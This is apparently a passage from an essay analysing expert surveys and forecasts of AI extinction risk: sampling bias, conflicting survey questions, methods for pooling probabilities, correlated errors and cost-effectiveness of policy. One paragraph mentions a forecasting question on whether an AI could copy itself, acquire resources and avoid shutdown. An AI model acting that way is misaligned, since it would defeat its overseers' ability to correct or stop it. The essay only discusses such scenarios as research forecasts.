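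The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that other answers in the 2023 round were absurd. Respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI. Mowshowitz thinks AI that does everything better than people would already be vastly better on the first day. He overstates the problem, because a machine 1% better and 1% cheaper at every task would meet the definition of HLMI. His criticism is stronger where respondents gave inconsistent probabilities for related events.

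A smaller and more recent poll has a similar inconsistency. In October 2026, the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, but only 19.4% thought current methods were enough to produce it. So at least three respondents said AGI exists without saying that current methods are enough to produce it. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is a much less demanding standard than HLMI, which helps explain why more than a fifth of these researchers think AGI has arrived while the median researcher in another group expects HLMI in 2042.

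The change in the dates between rounds is better evidence than the dates themselves. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for HLMI moved 17 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 66 years earlier. The questions were nearly identical in the first three rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so wording can't explain the shift. AI Impacts invited researchers from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues from 2023 onward, which could account for part of it. But the dates kept moving earlier between 2023 and 2024, and the shift fits the evidence from benchmarks that AI improved faster than researchers had expected.

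Even so, the date for HLMI has moved only 19 years since 2016, about a third of the current gap between the answers to the two questions. A plan based on 2042 therefore depends more on which question the survey asked than on what researchers learned about AI in those eight years.

### Who answers

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 round, and a commenter objected that only 15% of those invited had taken part. Researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and they would probably have given lower estimates of the risk. The objection applies even more strongly to the 2024 round, which had a 10% response rate.

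AI Impacts checked for nonresponse bias in 2023 by comparing response rates across groups of researchers, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This comparison would have shown if the survey had reached mainly young researchers or mainly Americans, but it can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to answer than calm ones of the same age and country, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't reply.

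To see how much such a bias could matter, suppose researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more are twice as likely to answer as everyone else. The 51% of respondents who gave such an estimate would then represent about 34% of the researchers invited. If they are three times as likely to answer, the figure is about 26%. The median would fall below 10% in both cases, but a substantial minority of researchers would still put the risk at 10% or more.

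Few people seem to have dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction or disempowerment. Of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 analysis, 1,489 (94%) answered one of the three. If there is a serious bias, it probably comes from differences between the researchers who started the survey and those who didn't.

An older survey shows how much the choice of group matters. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how likely the long-run result was to be an existential catastrophe.

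| Group | People invited | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at AGI conferences | 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |

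The groups gave similar dates but very different estimates of the danger, and those that saw more danger were more likely to reply. Across everyone who answered, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who replied would lower that average to about 12%. Only 170 people took part, more than a decade ago, so the figures are weak evidence of opinion today. But they are a reason to take the commenter's objection seriously, because a similar pattern within a single profession would raise its average in the same way.

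ESPAI could also have the opposite bias. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish much less at the venues it used. Many insiders are more worried than academics, so including more of them might raise the estimates of risk. But it might not, because plenty of company researchers do not work closely with the most advanced models. In a 2024 University College London survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

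A perfect sample would solve only part of this problem. The people who see unreleased models are a small share of all AI researchers, and a median gives their answers no extra weight. Even if all of them expected AGI within three years, the median would barely move. Learning what these insiders think requires surveying them separately.

Self-selection was much stronger in a survey of the audience at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to an adapted version of the ESPAI question, asked before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic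 researchers in any subject.

The median answer was between 40% and 60% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording explains some of the difference, because the Harvard respondents were told to assume that companies would proceed largely without outside interference. But most of it probably comes from who attends a lecture with that title. Before the event, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 student survey.

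After an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the audience's median estimate was between 60% and 80%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times as likely if the event tended to raise people's estimates as if people were equally likely to move either way. This is strong evidence that the event changed minds, but no evidence that the new estimates are more accurate. People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

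### Ten per cent risk, three per cent main worry

The University College London survey seems at first to contradict AI Impacts. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but only about 5.3% of those invited finished it.

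Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to speculative dangers, and think it suggests that most researchers see AI as a normal technology.

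A person can think extinction 10% likely and still name something else as their main worry. Most homeowners insure against fire, but few would call it their biggest worry about the house, because damp and mortgage payments are more likely to trouble them this year. Similarly, someone who feels sure that AI will spread false news may mention that before a catastrophe they consider 10% likely.

AI Impacts' respondents show the same pattern. When they rated scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, for instance through fake videos, while only 46% said this of powerful AI with badly set goals. The two surveys therefore roughly agree about which worries are most common. AI Impacts also asked the same researchers how likely extinction or disempowerment was, and their median answer was 10%.

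The 3.4% looks less striking beside the other answers. Respondents could name anything, so no single worry was common. Malicious use was named most often, by 10.6%, while 7.1% named jobs and 4.0% named privacy. The privacy figure doesn't mean that the other 96% think privacy is unimportant, and the same caution applies to the 3.4%.

The figure also depends on how the team categorized answers. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, whereas ESPAI's main risk question covers both disempowerment and extinction. Together, the three categories make up at most 8.4% of answers, or less if some answers fell into more than one. The maximum would be just below the share for misinformation, 8.8%.

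The survey gives only mixed support to the idea that researchers see AI as normal technology. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, which is consistent with that idea. But 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, so some respondents may have had something modest in mind, but most people would not call a machine that matches human intelligence normal.

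Optimism and fear about AI often go together. In the 2023 ESPAI round, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues make a better criticism of AI Impacts: asking researchers for probabilities assumes they have special knowledge of the future. A respondent who thinks nobody can know has to enter a number or skip the question. Svenska Dagbladet's poll of Nordic researchers avoided this problem, and Omni reported that some of them answered that too little is known to make an estimate. We can't tell from ESPAI's median how many of its respondents felt the same way but entered 10% anyway.

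The open question has the opposite weakness, because answers to it show what comes to mind first, which in the summer of 2024 partly reflected the news. A government should use the London survey to learn which harms researchers notice in their work, but it should use ESPAI to learn whether they rule out catastrophe, since someone who never mentioned extinction could put its probability at zero or at 20%.

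### Forecasting a vote instead of an event

In the first wave of its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each description as the closest match to what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report, originally presented this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen, although the question had not asked for a probability.

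The institute had a sensible reason for asking about a vote. No instrument measures whether progress has been "rapid", so it needed some way to score the forecasts later, and the panel's judgement would provide one. But a predicted share of votes equals a probability only if everyone would agree on what had happened. Otherwise the prediction is:

expected share = (chance of rapid progress × share who call it rapid if it happens) + (chance of anything else × share who call that rapid)

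Three imaginary panellists with very different beliefs could give the same answer:

| Panellist | Chance of rapid progress | Share who call it rapid if it happens | Share who call it rapid if it doesn't | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects full agreement | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Thinks rapid progress very unlikely | 2% | 80% | 22% | 23% |
| Thinks rapid progress fairly likely | 35% | 60% | 3% | 23% |

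The panellist in the second row almost rules out the rapid scenario, but expects some colleagues to describe lesser progress as rapid. Reporting her answer as a probability makes her seem more than ten times as confident in rapid progress as she is. The same mistake understates how strongly the panellist in the third row expects rapid progress. For a scenario that most people consider extreme, the mistake is more likely to overstate panellists' belief in it.

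The institute corrected the reporting after the blogger titotal criticised it. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The institute changed the announcement in the same way. The original data are still useful for learning how the panel expects to vote.

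Even after the correction, the 23% is not a forecast of any particular achievement. Panellists will have to choose the closest of the three descriptions, so some may choose the rapid one even if several of the achievements in it never happen. LEAP's question about AGI avoids the main fault because it has panellists estimate the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a panellist who thinks this has a 2% chance can answer 2%.

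### What a median is evidence for

ESPAI is strong evidence about what AI researchers believe. It found that 51% of respondents take the danger seriously, too many to be just a few eccentrics or company salesmen, even after a generous allowance for worried people being more likely to reply. It also found no consensus that AI will probably kill everyone, since a quarter of respondents put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less.

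The researchers' median estimate is much weaker evidence about the danger itself. Suppose the probability that researchers would give a median of 10% is 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which moves a reader who started at 5% to about 7%. These inputs are invented, but a much higher ratio would be hard to defend because most of the AI experts in Field's survey barely knew one of the main arguments for danger.

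The survey's large sample reduces only random error. With 1,489 answers, chance in who happened to reply would usually shift the 51% by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. But if most respondents took their estimates from the same few books, colleagues or news stories, any mistake in those sources would remain even if the survey asked another 10,000 people who relied on them. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes a similar warning from the team behind the 2023 round, that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

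The median date deserves somewhat more weight than the median risk, because researchers have had feedback on the smaller steps towards HLMI. It is a reason to take HLMI within twenty years seriously, but not to favour 2042 over 2035 or 2055. The answers date from December 2024, before the Hugging Face break-in and nearly two years of faster progress than most forecasters expected, so researchers asked today might well give an earlier year.

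When AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower. A median of 10% therefore doesn't imply that researchers want AI to slow down. They agreed much more about safety research, and 72% wanted more of it.

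## How to combine opinions that conflict

In the latest ESPAI round, a quarter of the researchers put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Many people conclude from a spread like this that nobody knows, and that their own hunch is therefore as good as any expert's.

Conflicting predictions are sometimes worthless. If ten astrologers make ten different predictions about a client's coming year, the client learns nothing, because they would have made the same predictions whatever the year was going to bring. But if ten doctors put the chance of a tumour returning at anything from 5% to 40%, their estimates depend at least partly on the patient's condition, and none is close to 0 or 100%. The patient shouldn't rely on any one figure, but it would be foolish to assume that the tumour can't return or that it certainly will.

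AI researchers deserve more trust than astrologers but less than doctors, since evidence constrains their claims about capabilities much more than their claims about extinction. But anyone who takes them even slightly seriously will find it hard to be confident that the risk of extinction is close to zero or close to 100%. If a reader thinks there is only a 10% chance that the people who put the risk at 20% are right, the reader's own estimate must be at least 2%, even if the risk is zero in every other case. To get below 0.1%, the reader would have to be more than 99.5% sure that those people are wrong. Likewise, someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk is close to zero can't put it much above 95%.

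The same arithmetic would work for a sect that expects the world to end next year, if a reader gave the sect one chance in ten of being right. So the arithmetic can't show that a group deserves to be taken seriously. AI researchers have a better claim than the sect because they have had some success forecasting what AI can do, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this success doesn't carry over to forecasting extinction.

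### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion in the XPT did little to close the gap between its AI experts and its superforecasters. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case that AI is dangerous, while others thought the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the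 subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled billions of people would normally not count, although it would count as disempowerment in ESPAI.

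The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The effect of the debate itself was probably even smaller. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The two groups still didn't overlap, since the most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.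 However, the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

Other adversarial collaborations have rarely produced a winner either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on 29 scholars who took part in 13 of them and finds that the most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem. All 29 had completed their projects, so the finding may be too favourable to the method.

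### The search for a question that would settle it

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 questions, called cruxes, whose answers might change people's minds. Most of the answers were due by 2030. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes, and about an hour on each of the four most promising. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

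One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

That doesn't mean that people would ignore the answer. A person's present estimate should already be an average of what they would believe after each possible answer:

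present estimate = (chance of yes × estimate if yes) + (chance of no × estimate if no)

The study gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a reassuring event is 20% likely. If the event happens, this person's estimate falls to 6.2%, but if it doesn't, which is more likely, the estimate rises only to 29.7%.

A single question can settle a large disagreement, so the Forecasting Research Institute is too pessimistic when it suggests, in a summary of the project, that no single question is likely to bring people together if they disagree a lot. It reasons that they would already disagree less if such a question existed. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 25% if a certain event happens and zero if it doesn't, but one thinks the event is 90% likely and the other 10%. Their estimates are 22.5% and 2.5%, and learning whether the event happened would close the gap completely.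 The project's search could have found a question like this, so its failure to do so suggests that the two groups disagreed about what events before 2030 would mean, as well as which ones would happen.

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

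The sceptics also saw a 30% chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, compared with 40% for the concerned group. The groups' views may differ more than these totals do, because two people can reach similar totals with different disasters in mind. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

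These figures reflected different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that cleverer species have often wiped out others on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems.

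A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann implies that rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start with the same probabilities, know each other's conclusions and know each other to be rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of shared starting probabilities is doubtful in practice. It was clearly false of these 22 people, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either side was irrational.

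One reader of the institute's summary faulted the concerned side's case, writing that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. Another reader thought the concerned side had to make a long argument, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it. The superforecasters' resistance deserves some weight, since long arguments about the future usually fail. But their poor forecasts of AI benchmarks in the XPT show that they can be too slow to expect a break with the past.

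### Two ways to average 20% and 0.12%

A reader who finds both groups credible might average their final estimates. The arithmetic mean is (20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2, or about 10.1%.

Another common method is the geometric mean of the odds. The calculation has three steps:

1. Turn each probability into odds. For 20%, this is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. For 0.12%, it is 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988, or about 0.0012.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives about 0.0173.
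3. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173, or about 1.7%.

A reader who trusts one group more can give it more weight. For the geometric mean, the weights become powers:

pooled odds = (first group's odds)^(first weight) × (second group's odds)^(second weight)

The weights must add up to 1, so double weight on the concerned group means two-thirds for them and one-third for the sceptics.

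| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Double weight on the sceptics | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Equal | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Double weight on the concerned group | 13.4% | 4.0% |

With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is about six times the geometric mean. Doubling the weight on the concerned group raises the arithmetic mean by only a third but multiplies the geometric mean by about 2.4. The geometric mean reaches 10% only if the concerned group gets 85% of the weight. People who argue about whom to trust seldom say how they would combine the estimates, although the method affects the result more here than the weights do.

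The arithmetic mean suits a reader who thinks that one group is right but can't tell which. If each group has an even chance of being right, the overall risk is halfway between their estimates. When one estimate is far lower than the other, its exact value hardly affects the result. For example, one sceptic's final estimate was 0.0001%, and averaging that with 20% gives 10.0%.

The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks both groups have looked at the same evidence and misjudged it by some multiple. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests this method, which he calls logarithmic pooling, for experts who read the same articles and reach different conclusions. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the reader pools the estimates before or after allowing for new evidence. If a discovery triples everyone's odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean comes to about 4.9%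 in either order, while the arithmetic mean comes to about 25% if the reader pools first and 22% if the reader pools afterwards.

But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, which people are especially bad at judging. Pooling the most extreme sceptic's 0.0001% with 20% gives only 0.05%. A single estimate of zero, like Huang's for 2030, would make the pooled figure zero however many people disagreed.

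Both methods give an answer between the two estimates, which is wrong if each expert has evidence that the other lacks. Suppose two experts have seen entirely separate evidence and estimate the risk at 15% and 20%. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence of safety, and the combined evidence lowers the estimate to about 4%. If both started at 1%, each has found strong evidence of danger, and the combined evidence raises the estimate to about 81%. This could matter when a laboratory employee with private test results agrees with an academic who has studied something else. It matters less for the 22, who spent eight weeks sharing their arguments.

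The evidence that the two sides share favours taking the geometric mean of their opinions, while their different assumptions about how the world works favour the arithmetic mean. Neither consideration is decisive, so a reader can defend any average from about 2% to 10%. Anyone who quotes an average of expert opinion should therefore say which kind it is.

### When 1,580 opinions are worth about five

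A bigger survey doesn't remove mistakes that its respondents share, and statisticians can calculate how much those mistakes reduce the value of extra opinions. The calculation uses r, the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

Suppose that n experts are equally accurate and that every pair of them has the same error correlation. If s² is the average squared size of one expert's error, then:

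average squared error of the group's mean = (s² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For independent experts, r is 0 and the right-hand side is just s² ÷ n. The second bracket therefore shows how many times larger the squared error becomes because the experts share mistakes. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent experts who would be just as accurate:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,580 researchers in the latest ESPAI round are equivalent to about five independent opinions, since 1,580 / (1 + 1,579 × 0.2) = 1,580 / 316.8 ≈ 5.

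| Number of experts | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,580 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, so with a correlation of 0.2, another 20,000 machine-learning researchers would add almost nothing. Adding fifty economists could raise the effective number from about 5 to nearly 10, if their errors also had a correlation of 0.2 with one another but none with the machine-learning researchers' errors, and the two groups were given equal weight.

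Nobody knows how correlated forecasters' errors are on extinction risk, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. Agreement alone doesn't show that forecasters share errors, since people can also agree because they are right, as astronomers do about the date of the next eclipse. But AI forecasters do seem to share errors on questions with known answers. In the XPT, for example, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. If two groups with such different training were wrong in the same direction, people within one profession probably share errors too.

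In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had come to light, though some might follow their friends. Either way, the crux suggests that the 11 people in each group watch one another closely, so their opinions should count for far less than 11 independent ones. It was therefore reasonable to treat each group as a single opinion when averaging 20% and 0.12%.

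### Hinton's two estimates

A reader can also count the same opinion twice without noticing, because one expert's estimate may already include other people's views. In a 2024 video, Hinton reportedly said that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He said that a figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know" was more like 10 to 20%.

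Hinton's figure above 50% is his independent impression, and 10 to 20% is his all-things-considered view. Someone consulting only Hinton should use the lower figure, since it already accounts for what others think. Readers who plan to average several experts should use the higher one, or they will double-count the people who disagree with him.

Hinton's public figure, say 15%, already takes into account the opinions of people he knows, including LeCun. Averaging it with a figure near zero for LeCun gives about 7.5%, while averaging Hinton's own 50% with LeCun's figure gives about 25%. Using the public figure lets the opinions of LeCun and Hinton's other less worried acquaintances lower the average a second time.

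Treating estimates as independent when they aren't can make agreement look stronger than it is. TechSpot quotes Hinton as saying he happened to agree with Elon Musk on "a 10 to 20 percent chance that these things will take over". A newspaper could present the two men as separate sources for that figure. But if Hinton's estimate is a blend of the opinions around him, it may partly reflect Musk's opinion or opinions that influenced them both.

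Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was not unreasonable, but it isn't clear whether this was his own view or one he had adjusted towards what he thought his colleagues believed. Interviewers could find out by asking experts for both figures. Surveys have the same problem, because some respondents probably report their own view and others an adjusted one. A survey with many adjusted answers shows less disagreement than there is.

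### What people disagree about

Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first, can show where a disagreement lies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its LEAP panel's answers to several such questions, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world where it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

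| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert thinks a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

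Three imaginary people show why it helps to separate the two scenarios. For simplicity, the table leaves out the possibility of moderate progress.

| Person | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 2% | 8.4% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Carla | 80% | 3% | 1% | 2.6% |

Ana and Ben disagree only about how fast AI will improve, so they should agree by 2030. Ana and Carla expect the same progress but disagree about how dangerous it would be, and watching AI improve won't resolve that. Ben and Carla seem to agree, but rapid progress would raise Ben's estimate to 10% and Carla's only to 3%. A survey that asked only for the overall risk would group Ben with Carla and separate them from Ana.

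The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration were more like Ana and Carla. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so its arrival alone would not settle their dispute.

Slowing AI down might cut the risk by less than four-fifths, despite the fivefold difference in the LEAP figures. If progress is rapid, countries might also be racing each other and governments might not be regulating the companies. Some of the extra danger could come from those conditions, which a law that slowed research might leave unchanged.

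Some disagreements are about values or definitions rather than predictions. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Conditional forecasts can help with facts and causes, but not when two people weigh the interests of future generations differently or mean different things by "doom". One participant in the adversarial collaboration later put the chance of doom at 20 to 30% but the chance of literal extinction below 5%, so this person could seem to agree with either side in a debate.

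The choice of outcome can change which group looks more worried. In the XPT, superforecasters gave much lower estimates of extinction than AI experts did. But on LEAP's question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert gave 62%, and the public gave 35%.

### Reporting a disagreement without averaging it

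The government-funded *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach by describing what AI can do and what risks it poses. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries. Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers and Kapoor belonged to the writing group, though these three could hardly have agreed on a probability of extinction. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent any particular contributor's views.

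In their summary, Bengio and colleagues describe several plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030 instead of averaging the experts' expectations. Progress might slow or level off, for example because data or energy run short. It might continue at its recent pace, or it might accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. They don't say there how likely each path is, though they also draw on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD.

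An average can hide disagreement. Nobody in the adversarial collaboration's sceptical group put the risk anywhere near the 10% average, so an official who heard only that figure would not learn that half the participants thought it far too high, or what the two sides were arguing about. A list of possibilities, with the reasons for each, would show the official both the disagreement and what to watch for.

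However, "plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and a list that includes slower, steady and faster progress will be correct whatever happens, so nobody can use it to find out whose judgement is better. An official with a limited budget also needs to know how likely a sudden acceleration is to decide how much to spend on preparing for it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, but that it is hard to find any who state them.

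As a compromise, Lohn proposes asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star and at least two don't, so the true chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three faces they saw has a star, but that answer leaves out that the other three faces are unknown.

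Experts' probabilities may likewise not show how much they don't know. Lohn shows that the sceptics' starting estimate of 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% could, in principle, reflect equally strong evidence for catastrophe. Suppose each group thinks that 0.05% of everything it would need to know points towards catastrophe. The sceptics think 49.95% points towards safety, which leaves 50% unknown. The concerned group thinks only 0.15% points towards safety, which leaves 99.8% unknown. Dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the known evidence gives 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. The two groups would then disagree only about how much evidence of safety there is.

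Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, because the concerned participants saw the fate of less intelligent species as evidence for catastrophe. His method also replaces one guess with two, and he concedes that both try to "quantify the unknowable". But the questions behind it are useful without the mathematics. LeCun's complete lack of worry would need strong evidence that AI will remain safe, because a lack of evidence for danger would justify only uncertainty. A confident prediction of doom would likewise need strong evidence of danger, and ignorance about future AI isn't such evidence.

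### How much depends on the figure

One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both risks were unacceptably high. Whether that is right depends on the policy's drawbacks and how much it would help.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today. A government could spend $10 billion on safety research that removes a hundredth of the risk. It could also impose a long slowdown that costs the world $20 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk. The expected number of lives each measure saves is 8 billion × the risk × the share of the risk removed. Dividing the measure's cost by that number gives the cost per life saved.

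| Measure | Cost per life at 0.12% risk | At 1.7% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $104,000 | $7,400 | $625 |
| Long slowdown | $21 million | $1.5 million | $125,000 |

If the government is willing to spend up to $10 million to save a life, the research is worth paying for even at the sceptics' estimate. The slowdown is worth it only if the risk is above 0.25%, which is higher than the sceptics' median but lower than either average of the two groups (1.7% or 10.1%). A government that used these inputs would therefore not need to decide which average was better.

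This reasoning is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about Pascal's wager. With the same inputs, the $10 billion would be worth spending on any threat to humanity with a probability above about 1 in 80,000. Nobody can reliably tell a threat that likely from one a thousand times less likely, and it would be possible to describe hundreds of them. Philosophers call this version of the problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary stranger who promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance it is true seems reason enough to hand over one's wallet.

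*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* sets conditions for avoiding this trap. Before such a calculation sways us, we should be confident of a lower limit on the probability and an upper limit on the impact, and we should have looked for other dangers that would score as high or higher. The case for a lower limit on the probability is stronger for AI than for the mugger's threat, because many people who know the technology put the risk at 1% or more, while only the mugger vouches for the threat. But their estimates are mostly guesses, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept them as a lower limit.

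The share of the risk that a measure would remove is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. A slowdown could increase the danger, for instance by handing the lead to a more reckless country. If it were just as likely to increase the danger as to reduce it by the same amount, its expected benefit would be zero, whether the risk was 0.12% or 20%. Supporters of an expensive measure therefore need evidence both that the danger is real and that the measure would work.

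Deciding to investigate a danger requires much less evidence than deciding on an expensive response to it. *Big bang, low bar* criticises an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed warnings about AI from Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, and others as "fearmongering narratives". The paper argues that the bar for taking a warning seriously should be low when so much is at stake, and that *Nature* can't have had the expertise to be certain enough to dismiss this one. This is a good argument for funding research into how dangerous AI is and which precautions would work, but a much weaker one for a $20 trillion slowdown, because a government that acted on every warning above such a low bar would soon run out of money.
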